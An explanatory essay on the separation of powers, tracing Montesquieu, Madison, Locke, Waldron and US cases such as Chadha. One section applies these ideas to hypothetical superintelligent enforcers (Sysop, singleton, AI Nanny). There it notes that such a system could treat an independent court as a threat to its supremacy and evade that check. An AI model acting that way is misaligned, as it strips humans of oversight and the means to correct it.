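# Separation of powers and the difficulty of telling governmental functions apart

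## The three powers of government and the four tasks of an enforcer

The separation of powers is the constitutional doctrine that no single person or institution should make the law, carry it out and judge disputes under it. Most democracies follow it in some form by setting up a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. A *function* is a kind of governmental work, such as making rules, while a *body* is the institution that does the work, such as a parliament or a court. Lawyers have argued for more than two centuries about which function a given act belongs to. The question matters in practice because, in modern states, the same agency often makes rules, investigates breaches and decides cases. A few writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a more extreme concentration of power in what amounts to a superintelligent enforcer, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people that holds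 a limited mandate to uphold certain rules worldwide. Anyone who wants to divide the powers of such a system can start from the record of attempts to divide those of human enforcers.

### Montesquieu's scheme

The classic text is the chapter on the English constitution in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (Montesquieu, 1748). Montesquieu, a French magistrate, first observes that people who hold power tend to abuse it, and infers that power has to check power. Chapter 6 then lists three powers. The first lets a ruler enact, amend and repeal laws. The second, which Montesquieu ties to the law of nations, lets the ruler make war and peace, exchange embassies and guard against invasion. The third lets the ruler punish criminals and settle disputes between individuals. Montesquieu calls the third the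 judiciary power and the second simply the executive.

Tax inspectors and police officers have no obvious place on that list, because executive power here means foreign policy and defence. A few paragraphs later in this founding text of the doctrine, Montesquieu gives a second definition without remarking on the change. He describes executive power as "executing the public resolutions", which is much closer to the present meaning.

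Montesquieu defines political liberty as the tranquillity of mind that comes from a person's belief in his own safety. He opposes combining the powers because people would then have reason to be afraid. He thinks nobody can have this liberty if the lawmakers also execute the laws, because they may pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over life and liberty, and a judge who has executive power can behave like an oppressor.

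Montesquieu did not think formal division was enough. Venice had given lawmaking to its council, execution to the *pregadi* (its senate) and judging to a court called the *quarantia*. But the members of all three came from the same hereditary nobility, so he concluded that they were almost the same power. He also allowed the bodies some involvement in each other's work. In his scheme, the monarch can reject a bill but cannot enact or amend one. The legislature cannot halt the executive, but it can examine how the laws have been carried out and punish ministers for bad counsel. The nobles' chamber, which is part of the legislature, tries impeachments.

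### Separating functions, bodies and persons

Much of the later confusion comes from the word "power" itself. The political scientist M.J.C. Vile found writers using it in at least five senses, among them a function, the body that performs it and the people who staff that body. Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, replaced the word where he could and set out a "pure doctrine" as a benchmark. It has three requirements:

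- distinct bodies: the state has a legislature, an executive and a judiciary;
- distinct functions: every act of government counts as legislative, executive or judicial, and each body keeps to its own kind;
- distinct persons: nobody belongs to more than one of the bodies.

A state can meet some of these and not others. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, ministers sit in the legislature, so the executive and legislature are separate bodies with overlapping membership. Venice had separate tribunals with different functions, but members of one class filled them all. Vile also thinks that separate bodies do some good even where they share functions, because different procedures, professional habits and colleagues give each body its own interest, which can restrain the others. If he is right, a constitution can get part of the benefit of separation even if no one has settled where one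 function ends and the next begins.

The requirement about functions is the most open to challenge of the three, because it depends on showing that all government acts in fact fall into three classes. Vile contrasts functions in this abstract sense with concrete jobs such as building roads or providing for defence. He notes that before Locke and Montesquieu, some writers preferred the concrete approach and divided sovereignty into six, seven or more attributes, including control of the coinage and of standard weights and measures.

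Under the pure doctrine, the only safeguard is that each body keeps to its own function, so that no group can run the whole state. Vile objects that the doctrine has no remedy when a body refuses to do so, since any other body that stepped in would also be going beyond its own function. Constitution-writers added a different idea, *checks and balances*, to provide a remedy. It gives each body a limited part in the functions of the others, such as an executive veto over bills or a legislative power of impeachment. The drawback is that each function no longer belongs to just one body.

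American constitutional law uses both ideas. Magill, in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, describes the conventional analysis as two mechanisms, one that places each power in its own branch and one that preserves a balance among the branches. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice?*, complains that people often conflate the reasons for the two. The legal scholar Kavanagh observes that no modern state has ever had strict separation in its complete form.

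### Madison's two admissions

The difference between the two ideas became a political issue in 1787 and 1788, when Americans debated whether to ratify the proposed Constitution. Its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, complained that it mingled the three powers. According to *Checks, Not Balances*, a law review article, they feared that voters would not know which official to hold responsible for a policy. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, answered them in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays, but conceded two things.

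Madison (1788) conceded in *The Federalist 37* that nobody skilled in the science of government had yet defined its "three great provinces" with sufficient certainty, and that questions arose daily in practice that puzzled the greatest experts. He gave three reasons why the drafters had found it so hard to draw boundaries of any kind: the object may be indistinct, the mind that studies it is imperfect, and words are too few and too ambiguous to express the result. He compared the problem to finding the line between plants and animals, but thought that the lines in nature are exact and only the observer is at fault, while in human institutions the object itself is also indistinct. A cleverer observer would therefore help with the second cause and perhaps the third, but not the first.

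In the same passage, Madison wrote that new laws remain more or less obscure until a series of discussions and court decisions settles what they mean. On that view, judges complete the lawmakers' work case by case, so making rules and applying them are not fully separate tasks.

Madison (1788) also conceded, in *The Federalist 47*, that the powers could be partly mixed. He agreed that the accumulation of all three in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", but denied that Montesquieu had forbidden one department a "partial agency" in the acts of another. On his reading, Montesquieu objected only to those who hold the *whole* power of one department exercising the whole power of another. Madison went through the constitutions of eleven states and found none that kept the departments absolutely separate. Maryland's framers had written that the powers ought to be forever separate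 and distinct, yet they let the legislature choose the governor and the governor choose the judges. New Hampshire's framers were more candid, asking only for as much separation as "the nature of a free government will admit".

Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 48*, went further and argued that some blending is necessary, because each department needs a constitutional control over the others. This was an effective reply to the Anti-Federalists but a loose test, since few arrangements would hand over the whole of two powers, and a rule against doing so permits nearly everything short of despotism. Madison evidently wanted something stricter, since he also wrote that some states had gone wrong by "too great a mixture", but he did not say how much was too much, and measuring mixture would require the definitions he had just said nobody had.

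Madison did not hold steadily to the tolerant view either. In 1793 President Washington proclaimed the United States neutral in the war between Britain and France. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers*, by the law professor Saikrishna Prakash, recounts how Alexander Hamilton defended the proclamation as part of executing the law of nations, while Madison insisted that only Congress could declare neutrality and that two departments could not share one function. The two men had written most of *The Federalist*, and within five years of its publication they disagreed about whether the proclamation was an executive or a legislative act.

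### One agency, several functions

An administrative agency is a public body that a legislature creates by statute, usually to write rules, investigate breaches and decide cases in one field. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress set up in 1914, polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers.

The FTC's commissioners write regulations, such as the Funeral Rule, which has required funeral homes to give customers itemised prices since 1984. The agency's staff investigate companies. They can demand documents and testimony, and they have visited funeral homes undercover to check whether customers are given the price lists. The commission also decides cases. When the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. An administrative law judge, who is an official of the agency, hears the evidence,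 and the commissioners then make the final decision, so the people who voted to accuse the company also vote on whether the accusation was correct. The company can challenge their decision in a federal court of appeals. The commission's power is also limited because the government must sue to collect a civil penalty, and presidents have disputed the commissioners' independence since the 1930s.

Prakash notes that this pattern is common in American government, both in independent commissions and in agencies under the president. Some lawyers think it violates the Constitution, while others think it sensible to give experts the means to change the law quickly.

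The FTC's work is easier to describe with four tasks than with Montesquieu's three powers. *Monitoring* is gathering information about whether people follow the rules, including through inspection and investigation. *Rule-setting* is setting standards for future conduct. *Adjudicating* is deciding whether a particular party has broken a rule and what the consequences should be. *Enforcing* is compelling compliance or imposing a penalty. Any enforcer has to get all four done somehow, whether the rules concern funeral prices or weapons.

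### The Sysop, the singleton and the AI Nanny

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study for AI that benefits people, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) sketched a "Sysop", or system operator, a superintelligent AI that would serve as the single underlying operating system for the Solar System. He reached the idea by asking what would happen if many powerful AIs each ran a community. Sooner or later one of them would be an aggressor and would take over every community without perfect defences. If perfect defences existed, a community's rulers could torture its inhabitants and nobody outside could stop them. A Sysop beneath all the communities would step in. For most purposes, people would not notice it. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a man can do whatever he likes with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, and then he gets an "illegal operation"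 error.

In producing that error message, the Sysop performs the functions of a whole legal system. It watches the man, applies a rule, judges his act and blocks it, all in one step, and Yudkowsky never divides these tasks. He considered the objection that no one entity can be trusted with power, and treated it as a factual claim which, if true, would lead a well-designed AI to favour many independent civilisations over a Sysop. He thought that the tendency to abuse power is a product of human evolution and that fear of minds in general is unfounded, though he admitted that his case for letting an AI acquire such power depended on this. Montesquieu's argument starts from the opposite premise, but he was writing about men. Yudkowsky's views have since changed considerably, and he now urges a global ban on superintelligence, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post on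 his career.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could fill this role. Bostrom imagines a machine that acts only as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security. A singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

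Bostrom does not divide the work himself but leaves room for a division. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, which would put at least some rule-setting outside the machine. A world republic with independent courts would also fit the definition of a singleton. However, such courts are in some tension with the singleton's power to defeat internal threats. A court that can stop the enforcer has to belong to the top-level agency, or the enforcer may be able to treat it as a threat.

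Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, considered a more temporary guardian. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) explores a "mildly superhuman" AI with surveillance powers that would prevent the Singularity (the upheaval that many expect from much smarter machines) or delay it until people understand how to make it go well. In an earlier essay, Goertzel called this a "powerful yet limited" system for keeping things on the planet under control. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, says the system would include a worldwide surveillance network and control of humanity's robots. Another summary, GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, adds that it would block any technology that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals when humans prompted it to, and hand over control to another AI at a set time.

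The Nanny's designer thus has the same machine monitor and enforce. The time limit and the openness to human prompting restrict what the machine may do and for how long, but they assign none of its tasks to anyone else. Designing these restrictions may also be no easier than designing a Sysop. In a paper cited on GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI.

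### Four tasks against three powers

We cannot divide such an enforcer by copying the constitutional model and giving each classical power its share of the tasks, because each power already performs all four. Each cell in the table gives a familiar example of the body at the head of the column performing the task.

| Task | Legislature | Executive | Judiciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Inquiries into how officials carry out the laws | Inspections and police investigations | Orders to produce evidence |
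| Rule-setting | Statutes | Agency regulations | Precedents that settle what a statute means |
| Adjudicating | Impeachment trials | Agency hearings | Court trials |
| Enforcing | Punishment for contempt of the legislature | Arrests and seizures | Fines and injunctions |

Each of the three powers has some part in each of the four tasks, though some tasks are more central to a power than others. Holding trials, for example, is not the main work of a legislature. Monitoring is hard to place because it has no classical power of its own. Montesquieu gave part of it to the legislature, while modern states leave most of it to executive officials, who often go on to prosecute what they find. Enforcing is split between the judiciary and the executive. Montesquieu counted the punishment of criminals as judicial work, but the officers who make the arrest and run the prison belong to the executive.

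According to *Structural Indeterminacy and the Separation of Powers*, American lawyers disagree largely about how to tell the powers apart and which of them the branches should share. Answering one question does not settle the other. Venice could say which tribunal did what but still ended up with something close to a single power, while the American states set up separate courts and legislatures without agreed definitions of the powers. For an enforcer with four tasks, human or artificial, the questions become whether anyone can tell which task a given act belongs to, and whether a designer can assign the tasks to separate bodies that do not perform each other's work.

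## Deciding what the separation is for

Which of the four tasks need separate bodies depends on the reason for separating them. Suppose a government appoints a factory inspector and lets her work alone. She writes a standard that requires guards on cutting machines, visits a workshop, finds a machine without a guard and fines the owner. She has set a rule, monitored, adjudicated and enforced. Many people would feel that something is wrong with this, but for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One critic would have someone else judge violations, another would have someone else write the standards, and a third might only want her to wait six months between writing a standard and inspecting workshops.

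The classic texts give little help in choosing among the reasons for separating powers. Waldron searched Montesquieu's chapter for an explanation of why combining powers destroys liberty and found mostly tautologies, such as the claim that the power to judge becomes arbitrary when joined to the power to legislate because the judge would then be the legislator. Waldron thinks Madison picked up the same habit. Other writers, before and since, have given real arguments for at least four purposes.

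### Keeping lawmakers under their own laws

In *Second Treatise of Government*, the English philosopher John Locke (1690) argued that it was "too great a temptation to human frailty" for the people who make the laws also to execute them, since they could exempt themselves and bend the law to their private advantage. He proposed an assembly that meets, legislates and breaks up. Its members then have to live under the laws they have passed, which gives them a reason to pass laws they can bear. As Waldron reconstructs the argument, it works only if the lawmakers have no say over prosecutions or trials, because otherwise they could steer the burden of a harsh law towards other people.

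This requires separating rule-setting from everything that comes after it, but not adjudicating from enforcing. Judging is not a separate power in Locke's chapter, where the three powers are the legislative, the executive and the *federative*. The federative power covers war, peace, alliances and all other dealings with outsiders. Locke considered it distinct from executive power because a legislature can settle in advance how subjects should treat one another but not how to respond to foreigners whose plans keep changing. He still wanted the same people to hold both powers, because each needs the force of the whole society, and he expected two independent commanders of that force to bring "disorder and ruin" sooner or later.

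Locke's case for separation also depends on a legislature with many members who go home between sessions. In chapter 13 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he concedes that a single lawmaker would always be in session and would naturally hold the supreme executive power as well.

The most damaging objection is that even the members of a dispersed assembly may never feel the burden of their own laws. Waldron notes that a fanatic may willingly bear the burden of an oppressive law, and that a law can single out people by race or gender so that its makers mostly escape it. Members of one party can also hold both legislative seats and executive posts, and look after each other.

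Locke weakened the scheme further. Chapter 14 of the *Second Treatise of Government* allows the executive *prerogative*, a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. He reasoned that legislatures are slow, are often not sitting and cannot foresee everything. In his example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading. He knew that this power was dangerous, because good princes leave precedents that worse successors exploit. If a ruler abuses prerogative while the legislature can meet only when he calls it, there is "no judge on earth" between ruler and legislature. The executive then decides for itself whether an emergency justifies the exception it wants, which is very close to the abuse that Locke wanted separation to prevent.

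Locke's argument in its narrow form hardly applies to the inspector, because she owns no factory and so gains nothing by exempting herself. It would apply if she or her brother ran a workshop. But a broader version of the same concern, that people should not judge their own case, does apply to her. If the owner says that the standard does not cover his machine, or that the guard was in place, she has to judge her own drafting or the accuracy of what she saw. Kavanagh, in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, points out that a body which reviews its own decisions may be too biased or self-interested to check them meaningfully. Someone else should therefore adjudicate, though the inspector could go on writing standards and looking for breaches as long as she has no stake in the trade.

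### Preventing concentrated power

The most familiar purpose of separation is to stop any one person or body from holding too much power. Waldron lists several reasons for this. Dispersing power limits the damage that a corrupt or mistaken official can do, and it gives citizens somewhere else to turn when one office fails them. It may also create healthy competition, or have symbolic value in a republic whose constitution is meant to have no sovereign.

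If the separation is meant to stop anyone from holding too much power, the functions need very little definition. Kavanagh observes that a constitution could achieve this purpose by scattering powers at random among many bodies. Nobody would have to know whether a given power was legislative or judicial. The purpose may require more divisions than three functions can supply, such as two chambers within a legislature, and it gives no reason to prefer dividing power by function over dividing it by territory or subject.

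Magill thinks the worry is out of date, at least for the United States. So many officials, with such different constituencies and ways of working, share federal power that she sees little chance of their colluding to concentrate it. This diffusion neither follows nor depends on the three-branch pattern. Others question the benefits of separation. According to Aziz Huq's essay *Libertarian Separation of Powers*, lawyers often assume that constitutional structure produces goods such as liberty, but have not examined the causal link closely enough. Krotoszynski (2012), in *The Separation of Legislative and Executive Powers*, writes that Americans "embrace inefficiency as the guardian of liberty", although efficient government elsewhere has not necessarily threatened liberty.

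Magill may well be right that nobody is about to take control of the whole federal government, but that is more reassuring for the nation than for an individual. The workshop owner deals with one inspector, and it is no comfort to him that thousands of other officials hold other powers.

The more power the inspector has, the more her mixed role conflicts with this purpose. It does little harm if she covers one town, can impose only small fines and can be overruled on appeal. If she covers every factory in the country and can fine without limit, she has too much power. The government could split her work by function, but it could also appoint a hundred inspectors, each of whom would still write rules, inspect and fine, but only in one district.

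### Matching the work to the body

Barber (2001), in *Prelude to the Separation of Powers*, argues that the core of every version of the doctrine is "the efficient allocation of function to form". Efficiency here means giving each task to the body best suited to it, a broader idea than speed or economy. Locke had already made a simple version of this argument when he wrote that lawmaking assemblies are usually too numerous, and so too slow, to execute the laws.

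Kavanagh develops the idea in more detail and says designers should look at who sits on a body, how it reaches decisions and what information, resources and expertise it has, then ask which tasks suit it. An elected assembly is well suited to making general rules because it hears from many sides and answers to voters. A court is well suited to settling disputes if it is independent of the parties and of the other branches.

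The resulting division of labour allows bodies to share a function. Courts and legislatures both make law, but a legislature can make a radical change with no basis in existing law, while judges mostly extend existing law case by case. Kavanagh's account does not necessarily rule out overlap in staff either. Her example is the British judges who used to sit in the upper house of Parliament, where convention required them to show self-restraint. Since even a well-chosen body can overreach, she adds checks and balances to the division of labour.

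Assigning functions by fitness can justify combining them as easily as dividing them. People defend agencies like the Federal Trade Commission by arguing that experts do the whole job best. Kavanagh can resist that conclusion because she counts independence and political legitimacy as part of what makes a body fit for a task. But "efficiency" then covers several values that can conflict, and she doesn't explain how to decide how much expertise to give up for a given gain in independence. Magill adds a practical difficulty: knowing which branch an official belongs to isn't enough to predict how the official will behave. A designer would need to study the particular pressures on each decision-maker.

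The inspector has seen more cutting machines than any member of the legislature, so she ought to help write the standard, though probably not alone, because she may hear too little from workers or from the firms that make the machines. Nobody is better placed to look for breaches. If the owner admits a breach, a small fine on the spot is less of a burden on everyone than a hearing, but if he disputes it, the case needs an independent judge. This approach draws the line within adjudication rather than between two functions, leaving admitted breaches to the inspector and disputed ones to the judge.

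### Making power pass through stages

Waldron is interested in how power is used against a person, regardless of who holds it or how much they hold. His ideal, which he calls *articulated governance*, is that the state should act against someone only through a series of distinct steps. He borrows an example from the jurist A.V. Dicey. A nobleman's servants lured Voltaire away from a duke's table and thrashed him while their master looked on, and when Voltaire complained, he was imprisoned in the Bastille. Even if Voltaire had deserved the thrashing, Waldron would want a statute, passed well beforehand, that prohibited what he did and set that punishment for it. He would also want a hearing at which Voltaire could answer his accusers, and then a formal decision about how and when to carry out the sentence, with time for an appeal. Waldron says the aim is to channel power rather than limit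 it, and to give the person several points at which to take part.

Waldron counts ten steps in a full version. It begins with debate about a policy in general terms and ends with enforcement of a court's order, and in between people get time to arrange their affairs around the new rule. He thinks the legislature has to do legislative work, settling the rule without considering any particular person, before a court takes up a particular person's case. It would therefore not be enough for three bodies to approve the same act. For the same reason, he objects to statutes that confiscate a particular individual's estate.

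Waldron cares less about where the steps take place. An agency may make rules, provided that, as far as possible, separate processes and perhaps separate staff handle rule-making, administration and adjudication. Of the four purposes, this one depends most on telling functions apart, because nobody can put the steps in order without knowing which is which.

One person can partly separate the functions of government by performing them in distinct steps. In Northern Ireland's Diplock courts, which often tried criminal cases without juries during the Troubles, a judge would give himself the directions he would have given a jury, make separate findings of fact and only then, if the verdict was guilty, pass sentence. Waldron prefers this to blurring the roles but does not think it is enough, and Thomas Hobbes's account of sovereignty illustrates why. Hobbes wanted one sovereign to hold every power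 and mostly expected the sovereign to use them in an orderly way, with published laws and courts. Yet he slipped back into arguing that whoever has the right to use the sword must also judge when to use it.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the separation of powers has much value for modern government, and Waldron concedes that his own version may also be impractical. He replies that the concerns about undifferentiated power would remain even if nobody could do anything about them. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it does not help a designer decide what to do when the drawbacks of following the steps are too great, as in Locke's fire, where a hearing for the owner of the house would come too late.

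Jeremy Bentham described an official much like the inspector, in a passage that Waldron cites. A *cadi*, or judge, finds underweight bread in a baker's shop and has the baker hanged. If the hanging is meant as a warning to other bakers, Bentham remarks, it is itself a sort of law against short weight. An inspector who thought of the guard rule in the workshop and issued the fine that afternoon would be doing the same thing with a milder penalty. Her conduct would be much less objectionable if she published the standard in January, gave owners until June to comply, inspected in July and heard the owner's reply before deciding on a fine. Waldron would still want other people to take over some of the steps. The timetable also leaves her judging a rule she wrote and observations she made herself, with almost as much power as before.

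### Dividing functions and balancing branches

Lawyers often pursue several of these purposes together and assume that they fit together. Magill challenged that assumption in an earlier article, *The Real Separation in Separation of Powers Law* (2000), arguing that separating functions and balancing branches are distinct aims and that achieving one does not produce the other. People may also want to separate functions for reasons unrelated to balance, as Waldron does.

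The aims can also conflict. Abolishing the presidential veto, for example, would make the functions purer but would tip the balance towards the legislature.

In later work, Magill argues that balance among the branches is a poor goal because nobody has described an ideal balance, and nobody can measure how much power each branch has or predict how a reform would change it. She also thinks it is a mistake to treat a branch as having a single interest opposed to those of the other branches, because the people within it have different incentives.

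The same conflict could arise if the government moved disputed fines from the inspector to a tribunal. If the tribunal may only apply her standard as written, the two functions are well separated, but she can draft in such detail that the tribunal decides only whether a guard was thirty centimetres high. If the tribunal may also strike out any standard it considers unreasonable, it can resist her, but it then shares in setting rules, and does so while judging a particular owner. Someone who mainly fears the inspector's dominance should want the tribunal to have this power, while someone who wants the rules settled in general terms, before anyone thinks about a particular owner, should prefer that it didn't.

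## Sorting acts by what they do

Settling the rules before applying them to a particular owner requires being able to tell a rule from a decision in a single case. The distinction seems easy in the factory inspector's work. She sets a rule when she requires guards on cutting machines, and she decides a case when she fines one owner for not having them. Lawyers have tried to turn that intuition into a test for any act of government, regardless of who performs it or what procedure they follow. They have asked whether the act is general or particular, whether it applies to the future or the past, whether it makes law or applies it, and whether it changes anyone's legal rights. American judges have used all of these tests, sometimes setting one against another in the same case.

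### General and particular acts

Under the oldest test, an act is legislative if it sets a rule for everyone who fits a description, but not if it decides about a particular person. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1810 that prescribing general rules was the legislature's province, while applying them to individuals "would seem to be the duty of other departments". Justice Lewis Powell relied on that sentence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation.

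The test works fairly well on two tax disputes from Denver that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged the cost of paving a street to the land beside it. The Court held that the landowners had a right to a hearing on what each of them owed, but not on the earlier question of whether to pave the street at all. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), two state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. A company that owned land there objected that it had had no chance to argue against the increase, and the Court held that it had no constitutional right to one.

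Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the second opinion, gave two reasons for the difference. The first was practical: when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct say in it, and government would stop if they tried. They are protected instead by their political power over those who make the rule. If the state had simply doubled the rate of tax, he pointed out, nobody would have expected a hearing for each taxpayer. The second reason was that the paving charge fell on a small number of owners, each "exceptionally affected" for individual reasons, while the 40 per cent rise rested on one finding, that assessors had undervalued property across the whole city. Holmes conceded that the rise could be unjust to an owner whose land was already assessed at its full value, but that owner had had an opportunity to appeal against the original valuation.

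The second reason is the better one, since a court with five thousand defendants still owes each of them a trial. An owner on the newly paved street may know something about her own plot that would change what she should pay, but the company knew no more than any other owner about whether Denver's assessors were too lenient. Ballotpedia's *Londoner v. City and County of Denver (1908)*, an entry in an online political encyclopedia, lists Holmes as one of two dissenters in the paving case. His dissent may explain why he later read the case so narrowly.

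Whether an act is general depends on the group in which one looks for exceptions. Even the valuation order, which treated all Denver landowners alike, singled out Denver among Colorado's counties for reasons specific to it. Holmes assumed that no representative of the city had been heard either, and did not think this mattered.

Private acts, which are statutes about a named person or company, are harder to classify. Congress has passed many of them in immigration cases. The Immigration Act of 1924 required the government to deport anyone in the country unlawfully, and a person who deserved an exception could get it only if both houses of Congress passed a bill about him and presented it to the President. In 1937 Representative Martin Dies complained that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without disposing of any. These bills set no general rule, so by Marshall's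 test Congress was not legislating when it passed them. Yet they went through every stage of legislation and created exceptions that no official had the authority to make.

Particularity also does not explain which private acts people object to. In 1940 Congress considered a bill to deport one named man, and Attorney General Robert Jackson protested that no act of Congress had ever singled out an individual for deportation. By then Congress had for years been passing bills to let named individuals stay. Powell drew the same distinction in *Chadha*, seeing little danger of oppression when Congress grants someone a benefit and a great deal when it decides that a particular person has no right to remain. The two kinds of bill are equally particular but differ in whether the person named has reason to fear the result.

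### Future and past

Holmes had proposed a different test in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Prentis v. Atlantic Coast Line* (1908). Virginia's constitution had set up a State Corporation Commission with legislative, judicial and executive powers over railways. In July 1906 the commission proposed capping passenger fares at two cents a mile, then heard the companies' objections. Its final order, in April 1907, set the cap at two cents for certain named railways and at two and a half, three or three and a half cents for others. The companies asked a federal court to block the order, arguing that fares this low confiscated their property.

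Virginia answered that the commission was a court, so it was covered by a federal statute that barred federal courts from halting proceedings in state courts. The argument was respectable, because the commission had given notice, taken evidence and heard both sides, and its task was to find out which fares were "reasonable and just", a standard already in the state constitution.

Holmes rejected this. A judicial inquiry, he wrote, establishes and enforces liabilities based on present or past facts, under laws assumed to exist already. Legislation looks to the future and changes conditions by making a new rule for some or all of those subject to its power. Fixing a fare was therefore legislative. The hearing made no difference, because legislatures hold hearings too, and a judge may have to investigate facts just to find out what the law is. In each case the final act determines the character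 of the inquiry before it. Holmes was willing to assume that the same commission would be a court if it later punished a railway for overcharging. He also held that Virginia's highest court would be acting legislatively if it confirmed the fares on appeal.

Under this classification, the findings were made in the course of legislation and could not bind the companies in a later lawsuit, so the companies would be able to dispute the facts again before a federal judge. They did not win outright, because Holmes thought they should first appeal to Virginia's own court, which might correct the fares.

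Holmes's test easily classifies an order that names its targets, which Marshall's test would probably treat as judicial. The federal statute that now defines an agency "rule" is consistent with Holmes's test on this point, since it covers statements of particular as well as general applicability. But suppose a state has only one railway. To set its fare, the commission must value the company's property and estimate its income at the proposed fare, and Holmes himself described these as pure matters of fact. They are also individual grounds of the kind that entitled the Denver landowners to a hearing. The order would be legislative because it governs future journeys, but the company would still have a strong claim to be present when the commission discussed its accounts.

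In *Smyth v. Ames*, an earlier case about Nebraska's railway rates, the U.S. Supreme Court had in effect divided the problem between the state and the courts. Setting rates was primarily a matter for the state, but a court could later review whether a rate was so low that it took a company's property without compensation, so the state's decision on that question was not final. Under this arrangement, no one has to classify rate-setting as a whole as legislative or judicial. It is enough to decide which questions about rates the rate-setter can settle finally.

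The test gives the wrong answer for some ordinary acts. A family court may order a father to pay a monthly sum until his child turns eighteen. The order governs years of future conduct, and the judge may have little guidance beyond a requirement that the sum be reasonable, but nobody regards it as legislation. Holmes could say that the father already owed support and the judge only worked out how much. But Virginia could likewise say that its railways already owed the public reasonable fares and that it only worked out the amount. The test also fails when a legislature validates old marriages after a defect in the ceremony comes to light, because the statute is legislation even though it deals only with the past.

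### Making law and applying it

Generality and futurity may both be rough signs of whether an official chooses the standard or follows one that someone else has chosen. On this view, an official makes law to the extent that the outcome depends on her choice, and applies it to the extent that existing law determines the outcome. For example, a legislature makes law when it picks a speed limit of 50 rather than 60, while a clerk who charges the fee printed in a table is applying the law. The test also classifies the private acts sensibly, as lawmaking, because existing law did not specify whom Congress should exempt.

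Sorting acts by what they do is difficult when a decision combines both kinds of work. After 1952, American law allowed the Attorney General to suspend the deportation of someone who had lived in the country for seven continuous years and was of good moral character, if expulsion would cause "extreme hardship" to that person or their close family. An official applies the law when he counts the seven years, but to decide whether the loss of a career is an extreme hardship, he has to settle partly for himself what the words cover. Even if he found extreme hardship, the statute left him free to refuse.

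In 1979 the immigration service proposed regulations listing the factors that should guide its discretion under several other provisions of the same act. It gave up two years later because, it said, no list could include every factor that might matter. Its officers therefore went on choosing the relevant factors as they decided each case, which would make it difficult to divide the work between a rule-setter and a judge.

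### *INS v. Chadha*

The broadest test separates the exercise of power from housekeeping by whether an act alters the rights or duties of anyone outside the institution that performs it. In *The Constitutional Principle of Separation of Powers* (1992), Merrill, a law professor, infers from this test that one chamber of Congress may act alone on matters such as its own procedures and staff. But if the chamber orders an official to expel someone from the country, the order affects the rights or duties of both the official and that person.

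One chamber did that to Jagdish Rai Chadha. He was born in Kenya, held a British passport and came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa, which ran out in 1972. He admitted that he could be deported and applied for a suspension of deportation. In June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that he met all three conditions and granted it. The law then required a report to Congress. Either house could veto the suspension by a resolution before the end of its next session, and if neither did, the Attorney General had to cancel the deportation.

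Nothing happened for a year and a half. On 12 December 1975, a week before the time ran out, the chairman of a House subcommittee introduced a resolution against six people, including Chadha. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and felt that these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution four days later without debate or a recorded vote, and members did not have the text in front of them. The resolution never went to the Senate or the President. The immigration judge, who thought he had no power to question the veto, ordered Chadha's deportation.

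In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court held the veto unconstitutional by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the seven. His main test was whether the House had altered legal rights. He found that it had, because its vote required the Attorney General to remove Chadha, who would otherwise have stayed. Burger added that, without the veto, Congress could have required the removal only by passing a statute, if at all. He also considered disagreement with the Attorney General's decision a matter of policy. He therefore concluded that the vote was legislative, which meant that it needed the approval of both houses and had to go to the President for signature or veto.

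This test covers far too much. Powell observed that changing a person's legal status doesn't make an act legislative, since courts do it all the time. Justice Byron White, who dissented, added that agencies' rules and decisions in individual cases also alter rights, yet no one submits them to both houses. Burger answered that the Attorney General was executing a statute when he suspended a deportation, because the statute limited him and the courts could hold him to it. But in the same opinion Burger said he knew of no case in which a court had reviewed a decision to *grant* a suspension, since nobody had both a reason and a right to appeal, and White made good use of this.

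White also disputed that the House had altered anything. On his reading, a suspension only postponed deportation. Chadha remained deportable unless the Attorney General, the House and the Senate all accepted a permanent change, which the two houses could do by staying silent. The House's objection therefore left Chadha's status as it was, just as the failure of a private bill in his favour would have. White saw the House's veto as a refusal to approve a change rather than as new law, and compared it to the President's veto, which doesn't make the President a lawmaker.

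Burger and White disagreed about whether the House's vote altered Chadha's rights because they used different baselines. Burger compared the result of the vote with what would have happened if the House had done nothing, while White compared it with Chadha's position before he applied. The statute gives some support to each baseline. Burger's seems closer to Chadha's position at the time of the vote, when he had a decision in his favour that would become permanent in three days, but the test doesn't specify which baseline a judge should use.

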